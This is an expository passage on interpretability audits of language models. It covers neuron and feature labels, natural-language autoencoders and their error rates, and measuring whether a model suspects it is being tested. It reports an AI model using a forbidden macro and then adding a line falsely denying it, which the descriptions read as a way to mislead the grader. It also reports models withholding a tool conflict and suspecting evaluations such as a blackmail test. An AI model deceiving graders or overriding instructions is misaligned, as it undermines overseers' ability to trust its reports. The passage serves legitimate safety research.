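Neurons can also help in audits of this kind. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original and used the differences to find hidden behaviours. An auditor can use a change in a neuron to decide where to look, even if the neuron's label is rough.

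### How Anthropic used explanations in its 2026 audits

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The tool has two parts, both based on the model under study. One turns a pattern of activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that text. The versions in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, but it does not directly require the text to be true.

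The descriptions contain false statements, at a rate that stayed roughly constant during training. For example, one described a text as mentioning a particular Korean chronicle, but the text, which was about Korean historical records, never named it. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and use other methods to check what they find. They could measure these error rates only for claims about the text, because there is no known answer against which to check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

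One case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how much the wording matters. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

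They then used a second method, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, and confirmed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. This supports their account of where the answer came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to mislead anyone. A report that said only "deception features were active" would have been much more alarming.

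In the Mythos Preview audit, the model used a macro after being told not to and added a line of code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone can read the code to check the macro and the false statement, but the evidence for the motive comes from the descriptions, so a careful report would state the motive with less confidence than the act.

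The researchers also measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to suspect it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them showed such a suspicion. Under this rule, if 1% of descriptions were wrongly flagged and the errors were independent, 39% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake.

To estimate the real rate, they ran the measure on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. The measure had picked up the topic of testing instead of a belief that a test was under way, so an accurate label would be "suspects a test, or is discussing one".

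The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. The researchers treat the 4% from the ordinary transcripts as a rough noise level, but that figure is based on two cases out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Results just above 5% could therefore be noise. Better evidence comes from experiments that made the model more or less likely to suspect a test, for example by making the prompts more realistic. The measure generally moved in the expected direction.

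The measure also missed cases. In a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged, largely because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure isn't calibrated and should be used to compare situations rather than to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

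Safety decisions may come to depend more on neuron and feature labels. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If a model's written reasoning shows less of what the model is doing, developers have to rely more on its activations. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents and explain their causes to the public, who can't easily check whether a label is right.

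### When a rough label is good enough

Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. This is most convincing when people use a label only to decide where to look. In the deception example, a person who reads the 105 transcripts on which the feature fires will find 60 deceptive ones, while 105 random transcripts would contain about ten. Even if the feature fired on twice as many honest transcripts, 40% of the transcripts it fired on would still be deceptive, four times the usual rate. The extra false alarms would rule out using the feature to stop tasks automatically, but a person reading the transcripts would only need some extra time.

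In Anthropic's Opus 4.6 audit, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model represented the other language long before it switched, as if it had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. Their conclusion therefore did not depend on every description being accurate.

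*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats automatically generated feature names as hypotheses. It tests them on new examples, with prompts that change one thing at a time, and by intervening on the features.

A misleading lead can still hinder an investigation. Some agents in the hidden-objective test had access to data from every stage of training, but they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. They did worse than agents that had only the early data. An overconfident label could similarly keep an auditor searching in the wrong place.

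Leads also can't show that a model is safe, because nobody checks the transcripts where the feature didn't fire. An auditor can correct for this by reading some of those too. In the deception example, a random sample of 100 of the 895 transcripts where the feature didn't fire has about a 99% chance of including at least one deceptive transcript, and would include four or five on average. Finding them would show that the feature misses a good deal of deception, and reading them might reveal what the missed cases have in common.

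The follow-up tests need to be able to show that the label is wrong. If someone suppressed the Llama feature labelled "references to coffee" and checked only texts about breakfast, the word "coffee" would probably disappear and the label would seem correct. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature on a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words such as "casket".
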